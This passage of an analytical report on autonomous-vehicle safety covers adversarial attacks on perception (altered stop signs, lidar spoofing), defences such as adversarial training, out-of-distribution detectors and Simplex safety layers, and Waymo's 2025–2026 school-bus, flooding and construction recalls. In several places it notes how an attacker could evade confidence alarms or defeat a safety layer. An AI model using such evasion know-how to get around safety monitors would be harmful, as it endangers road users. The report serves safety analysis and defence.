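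The graphs are qualitative, so they can't give the probability that an attack will reach the brakes. They also leave out end-to-end driving systems, which may have no separate tracker or prediction module to examine.

### Where the vulnerabilities entered

All of these attacks enter during operation, but the weaknesses they exploit are older.

| Weakness | Entry stage | Earliest check that could expose it |
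|---|---|---|
| A small change to a sign defeats the detector | Model learning | Altered signs in the verification tests |
| The car relies on one camera model to know that it must stop | System design | Analysis of what happens if the model misses a sign |
| The lidar accepts imitation pulses | Choice of sensor | Spoofing tests on candidate sensors |
| One sensor can override all the others | Design of the fusion step | Tracing a false object through the system |
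| A brief change of label erases an object's history | Design of the tracker | Deliberately changing labels in recorded data |

Neural networks are generally vulnerable to evasion attacks, so the detector's weakness is closer to a known limit of the technology than to a particular training team's mistake. Relying on the detector alone at a junction is a design decision, and a more avoidable flaw. An investigator should record both weaknesses, since retraining the detector wouldn't give the car a second source of information about the stop sign.

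Car makers already have a procedure for finding such weaknesses during design. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 calls for a threat analysis and risk assessment, which Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) describe in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*. Engineers list what needs protection, the harm an attack could do and the threats that could cause it. They then work out the paths an attacker could take and rate how feasible each is, based on the time, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires.

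In an example from the standard, an attacker enters through a car's Bluetooth connection, passes through several of the car's computers and uses a false message to turn off the headlamps at night. The Bluetooth connection isn't part of the headlamp system, so engineers who examined only the lamps and their controls could miss this entry point. For an altered stop sign, the analysis could begin with a car entering a junction without stopping and work back to the sign.

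The standard doesn't prescribe a method for finding attack paths. Marques and colleagues make the search more systematic by using a public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns, though it can't cover attacks that nobody has described yet.

### Adversarial training and redundant sensors

The most direct remedy for the detector is adversarial training. Developers search for image changes that cause the model to make errors, add the altered images to the training data with their correct labels, and repeat the process as the model improves. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) lists its drawbacks as heavy computation and protection limited to specific kinds of attack. The computation is heavy because training includes a search for harmful changes, and the protection is limited because the model learns to resist only the kinds of change that the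 search covers. A detector trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail on a sign with a few bold stickers.

Redundant sensors work at a later point in the system. Tsai and colleagues note that extra sensors help against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows the sensor and targets it. For example, two identical cameras would record the same stickers. Sensors of different types are harder to fool at the same time, although combining lidar and camera data doesn't reliably stop a coordinated attack on both.

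How a system combines its sensors' outputs matters as much as how many sensors it has. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes, independently of each other.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Brake only if both report an obstacle | 1.99% | 0.01% |

An attacker who fools either sensor can stop the car under the first rule or hide an obstacle under the second. Designers can choose which danger to reduce, but neither simple rule removes both.

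### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input differs from the model's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives three examples of traffic signs that a car built for Europe might misread. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few images of it. The model may also have failed to learn a third sign because of how its developers set up the training. The detector could catch the first two but might pass the third, because it resembles the training data.

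Developers can build the detector into the model or run it as a separate program. A built-in detector needs less computing, but its performance depends on the model it checks. A separate detector's results can be more independent of that model.

The simplest estimate of uncertainty is the model's own confidence, which can be badly wrong during an attack. In the sticker experiment, the classifier trained mostly on German signs misread 12 of the 15 photographs as the chosen speed limit, eight of them with at least 94% confidence. The American classifier's confidence in its wrong answers was 37% to 79%, so an alarm for low confidence might have caught many of them. But an attacker who knew about the alarm could look for a pattern that also produced high confidence.

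False alarms limit how sensitive any such detector can be. The review recommends that the system's specification set a maximum false-alarm rate at a required detection rate. The false-alarm rate has to be very low, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the images from a camera taking 20 a second will raise an average of 12 false alarms a minute. Raising an alarm only after several flagged images in a row would help, but the benefit is limited because rain or a dirty lens affects many successive images.

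Anomaly detectors that monitor the vehicle's behaviour have the same trade-off. The detector described by Tsai and colleagues compares the vehicle's behaviour with a stored model of normal driving and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events. An inaccurate model can increase both missed attacks and false alarms.

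### Handing over to a simpler controller

After an alarm, the vehicle needs a safe fallback. One approach, Simplex, pairs a capable but unverified system with a simpler one that engineers can prove safe. A runtime monitor lets the capable system drive until it outputs an unsafe command, then switches control to the simpler system.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer that detects obstacles a trained driving model has missed. The layer applies a conventional geometric method to lidar data. The method is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the method's settings. Engineers can use this limit to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time.

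In simulation, the group made the trained model ignore an obstacle in the car's lane. The car crashed in every run without the safety layer and always stopped with it. They then moved the obstacle to the neighbouring lane, where the car could pass it safely, and ran each design 10 times.

| Design | Collisions | Runs in which the car finished its route |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 0 | 100% |
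| Earlier safety layer | 0 | 10% |
| New safety layer, with lane information | 0 | 70% |

The earlier safety layer thus kept the car from finishing nine out of ten runs, although the obstacle was harmless. The new layer uses the trained model's lane boundaries to decide whether an obstacle is in the way. For an obstacle in the next lane, it eases off the throttle instead of braking hard.

Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer from relying on unverified information like this. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane information is correct and comes from a function independent of obstacle detection. The information also cannot come from any earlier step that the trained obstacle detector depends on, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and its backup. If the trained model gets both the lanes and the obstacle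 wrong, neither safety layer guarantees safety, and the new one can be riskier.

The guarantees assume that every sensor works correctly and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. Lidar spoofing violates the first assumption, so an attacker who can mask a real obstacle in the lidar data could defeat the safety layer as well.

The safety layer could stop the car if stickers hid a parked lorry from the camera, but not if they hid a stop sign, because it detects obstacles and doesn't recognise signs. The car could then drive into crossing traffic, a case the guarantee doesn't cover. Designers would have to provide for that case separately. A stored map of stop signs would help, as it does against a backdoor.

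## Software updates: Waymo and stopped school buses

An operator can replace the driving software in a whole fleet within weeks, so one flawed update can quickly affect thousands of cars. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in 2025. After an update, some of them slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. Waymo changed the software again that November, but its cars continued to pass stopped buses, and federal investigators have not yet established why.

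An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in place.

### An old rule and a new prediction method

The main account of the flaw is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that Waymo filled in for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. No outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed Waymo's explanation.

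The software already contained a rule against impeding priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Together, the rule and the new predictions could produce this sequence:

1. The car slows or stops for a school bus with its red lights flashing.
2. The software concludes that the car may be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
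3. The rule then favours moving, so that the car no longer blocks that vehicle.
4. The car drives past the bus while the lights are still flashing or the arm is still out.

According to Waymo, the rule had never caused this behaviour before the August release. The rule makes sense in other situations, such as when a city bus is trying to pull out. The design did not give higher priority to staying still near a school bus with active signals, and Waymo's repair added that priority. The form does not describe any correction to the prediction method.

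The flaw therefore has two entry stages. The missing priority entered during design and lay dormant until the August update produced the predictions that activated it. If Waymo had recorded only the update, its engineers might have restored the old predictions without fixing the rule, which could then misfire after a later change. The result is still a regression because, on Waymo's account, the cars handled these encounters acceptably before the update and worse after it.

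Engineers using STPA could have found the conflict before anyone changed the predictions, because the command "move out of the way" is plainly dangerous while children are crossing the road.

### From release to recall

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the arm is back |
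| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the flaw |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in all affected cars, in steps |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
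| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo owns all the cars affected by the recall and had finished updating them, without garage visits, more than three weeks before it filed the report.

Waymo's monitoring worked well at first, picking up the first known event three days before the first linked citation. The repair was slower, and the last car got its update eight weeks after that event. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation on 17 October, estimates that the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the cars covered roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks, though many had the new software by the end. Waymo reports no collisions related to the flaw.

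NHTSA acted on a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus and at first stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. This incident may not be the event in Waymo's chronology, in which the car slowed to 5 mph.

The August release may not explain every incident, because some may have happened before it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, the latest on 11 November, but doesn't date them all.

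Koopman explains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour predated the software release, Waymo either did not know about it or did not act until the public complained. If the release introduced it, validation missed it, and the safety record from earlier miles was weak evidence about the new software. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release. The criticism about mileage is strong for rare situations such as school buses, but weaker for everyday driving, because a fleet covering two million miles a week soon builds up a new record there.

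### Whether the repair worked

The Austin Independent School District in Texas soon complained that the repair had failed. Its buses carry cameras that photograph passing vehicles. Government Technology's *Waymo Taxis Recalled After Passing School Bus Stop Signs* quotes a letter from the district reporting 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one violation, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

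Waymo was still installing the repair until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five violations may have had the old software. The violations are weak evidence that the repair didn't work, but better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early.

The later violations are more troubling. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that the district had counted 20 violations by early December. The count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

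These counts don't show clearly whether the repair reduced the problem. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* quotes the district's November letter, which gave an average of 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, the expected number for the eight weeks from 19 November to 14 January is 12, but the count rose by only five. If violations occur independently, the chance of five or fewer is about 2%. But the eight weeks include Thanksgiving and the Christmas holidays. If schools were open for only five of those weeks, the expected number falls to 7.5, and the chance of five or fewer rises to about 24%.

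Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a much better measure. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), but no such rate appears to be public.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The best-documented later incident took place in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of a five-lane street. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), states that the car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises driverless cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus, whose red lights were flashing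 and whose two stop arms were out.

Here the car waited until a person gave it false information, so the flaw appears to differ from the one in August, when the software moved the car off on its own. In the 2004 vocabulary, the wrong answer was a fault that arose in operation, outside the car. It had such a large effect because one assistant's answer was apparently enough to release the car, a dependence introduced during design. Unlike the inattentive safety driver in Tempe, the assistant responded when needed, but gave the wrong answer.

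The NTSB has not explained the assistant's answer. The assistant may have made a mistake, or the video may have been late or unclear. Flashing lights can also be dark when a camera takes a picture. The wording of the question may have contributed too, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, and a "No" could refer to either. Depending on the explanation, the flaw would lie in the assistant's training, the video link or the design of the interface.

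Even a small error rate matters in a large fleet. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 5,000 school buses a week, 2% of these encounters lead to a question, and assistants wrongly answer "No" to 1% of the questions. That makes 100 questions and one wrongly released car a week. Requiring two assistants to agree would reduce this to about one car every two years if their mistakes were independent, which they wouldn't be if both were looking at the same dark image.

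Waymo could also have the car disregard a "No" while its own detectors indicate a substantial probability that the bus's signals are active. The car would sometimes wait beside a bus unnecessarily, but that is much less harmful than hitting a child.

NHTSA had already asked about this weak point. In its December information request, it told Waymo to describe the criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to decide whether a car may proceed near a stopped school bus. The 12 January incident happened less than six weeks later.

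### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

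NHTSA has established that violations continued after 17 November 2025 and that its list includes more violations after that date than before it. It is still investigating whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately and has not determined a probable cause.

The fact that most violations came after the repair doesn't prove that it failed, because the later period was much longer. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while the following year contained perhaps 35 school weeks. If the repair had halved violations from two a week to one, there would be 18 before it and 35 after it, so two-thirds would still come after the repair. But a repair that removed the main cause should have cut the rate by much more than half, so the continuing violations suggest that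 the repair was incomplete or that there were other causes. The remote assistant's answer is a known example of another cause.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* adds that Waymo will answer NHTSA's questions and would welcome further discussion of recall procedures for software that operators can keep updating.

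Waymo's reply and NHTSA's count can both be correct, since most of the later incidents may have happened between November and March. The lack of citations is encouraging in Austin, where cameras record violations. It is weaker evidence elsewhere, and Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses are on the road.

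### Are the cars better than human drivers?

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". Koopman disagrees and estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and doesn't show the calculation.

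The Austin figures allow a rough comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Peña says that human drivers there used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, or about 280 a week over 36 school weeks. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 a week, so their rate per encounter would have matched the human drivers' only if they accounted for about one in every 185 encounters with the district's stopped buses. That seems a large share for one taxi fleet in a big city, although taxis spend more of the day on the road than private cars do.

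Waymo's claim is about the period after the repair, when one violation per school week would require a share of about one in 280. But Peña also credits the district with reducing human violations, so today's drivers are harder to match. The claim could still be true, but Waymo would need to publish its violation rate per encounter to show it.

Human drivers set a low standard. On 12 January, five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo car, four of them before the car moved. But a comparison with human drivers can't show whether a repair worked, because a car that is better than the average driver may still have a known flaw that its owner can correct.

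### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo issued two further recalls in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. Perception had worked, but the software's response was inadequate because the car only slowed down and drove on.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns freeway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes these failures to missed construction zones, software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

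| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Software covered | From 20 August 2025 until the 5 November release | From March 2022 | From March 2022 |
| First response | Hotfix | Limits on where and when cars drive | Limits on freeway driving |
| Most likely type | Regression | Gap present from the start | Gap present from the start |

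The last row relies mainly on the dates. Waymo traces the school-bus flaw to a particular release, while the other two recalls cover software going back to 2022, with no update identified as having changed the behaviour. The dates are suggestive but not conclusive, because they show which software Waymo recalled and not necessarily when each flaw entered. The classification is least certain for the construction-zone flaw, because a later update could have changed how much weight the software gave different hazards, and the recall report doesn't show where that weighting came from.

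The distinction affects the choice of repair because engineers can compare a regression with the last good version, whereas a gap may have been present in every version. In both the school-bus and construction recalls, though, a rule for avoiding one problem could override a more important reason to stop or stay out.

### Checks on software that keeps changing

The earliest check on an update is for engineers to rerun a set of regression scenarios, which are recorded or simulated situations with a required outcome. A school-bus scenario has to continue until the bus folds its stop arm back. If it ended as soon as the car stopped, the August release could have passed, because the car's error was to start moving again after stopping.

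Engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every case in which one version stays stopped and the other drives on. If the flaw appeared in one encounter in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it. Waymo told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so recordings from the previous spring might well have been enough. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo ran such a comparison.

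In a staged release, the operator updates a few cars first and expands the release if they perform well. A small trial can easily miss a flaw that rarely causes incidents. Suppose the August flaw caused two known incidents a week in a fleet of 2,000 cars, NHTSA's estimate of the fleet's size that October. That is one incident per 1,000 car-weeks. A three-week trial with 100 cars would average 0.3 incidents and have a 74% chance of producing none. Waymo's first known event came about a week after wide deployment, as one would expect if the flaw was too rare to appear in a small trial.

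The release date probably made matters worse, because American schools are only just reopening in August and any road tests before the release would have taken place largely in the holidays. An operator could delay wide deployment until the updated cars have encountered a set number of school buses, rather than for a set number of weeks.

Fleet monitoring tracks changes in the rate of an event across many cars, whereas the monitors inside a vehicle check that car's situation from moment to moment. Fleet monitoring led Waymo to the August flaw, but its results depend on who or what decides whether an event was a violation. A monitor that accepted remote assistants' answers as correct would have recorded the 12 January incident as a car legally passing an inactive bus. The cameras on Austin's buses don't have this weakness because they are independent of Waymo's software and staff.

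Footage from those cameras could also have provided a quick test of the repair. If violations had continued at 1.5 a week, there would have been only a 5% chance of two school weeks without one. Waymo finished the update on 17 November, so the Austin data could have given a provisional result by early December, before the company filed the recall report. Two school weeks without violations would have shown an improvement, but not that the problem was gone.

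Drift is a change in the conditions a system meets, or in the behaviour those conditions require, while the software stays the same. Engineers detect it by comparing recent inputs or decisions with earlier ones. The return of school buses every August is an example of predictable drift. Engineers can tell drift from a regression during a staged release by comparing cars running the old and new versions in the same week and the same city. If both groups behave differently from before, the surroundings have probably changed, but if only the updated cars do, the update is the more likely cause.

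Drift detection works better on common internal decisions than on rare violations. Suppose the software judged that the car was blocking a priority vehicle in 1% of 2,000 encounters before an update and in 3% of 2,000 afterwards. The standard error of the difference is

√[0.02 × 0.98 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)] ≈ 0.0044

The rise of 0.02 is about 4.5 times that, which is far too large to be chance. Engineers could have noticed a change like this in the August release before any car passed a bus, but only if they had thought to track that decision.

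Once an operator knows that an update is harmful, it can roll the fleet back to the previous version. According to Waymo, the software from before August did not have the problem, so a rollback in October might have ended these violations sooner than the hotfix, which didn't reach every car until 17 November. The recall report doesn't mention whether Waymo considered one. Rolling back also has drawbacks, since it removes every other improvement in the release and the older software may not work with newer maps. A rollback would not have addressed the remote assistant's answer, and it can't fix a gap that was in every earlier version.

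Limits on operation work even when nobody has found the cause. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused. Complying would have suspended service for more than eight hours each school day, including both rush hours. Koopman lists less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or keeping the cars away from buses whose locations parents can already follow in tracking apps.

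Waymo imposed limits much more quickly in 2026. On the day of the April incident, it restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding, and Transport Topics reports that it temporarily suspended service in the city concerned. It also restricted freeway driving after the construction incidents, and resumed freeway operations on 25 June.

Limits on driving can miss situations that nobody anticipated. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' ability to recognize closures, yet seven cars still entered closed lanes in the Bay Area a month later. Austin requested a broader, simpler limit. If Waymo had kept its cars off the road during those hours until the bus cameras and its own tests indicated that the repair worked, it would have avoided nearly all encounters with the district's buses, including the one at 7:55 a.m. on 12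 January.
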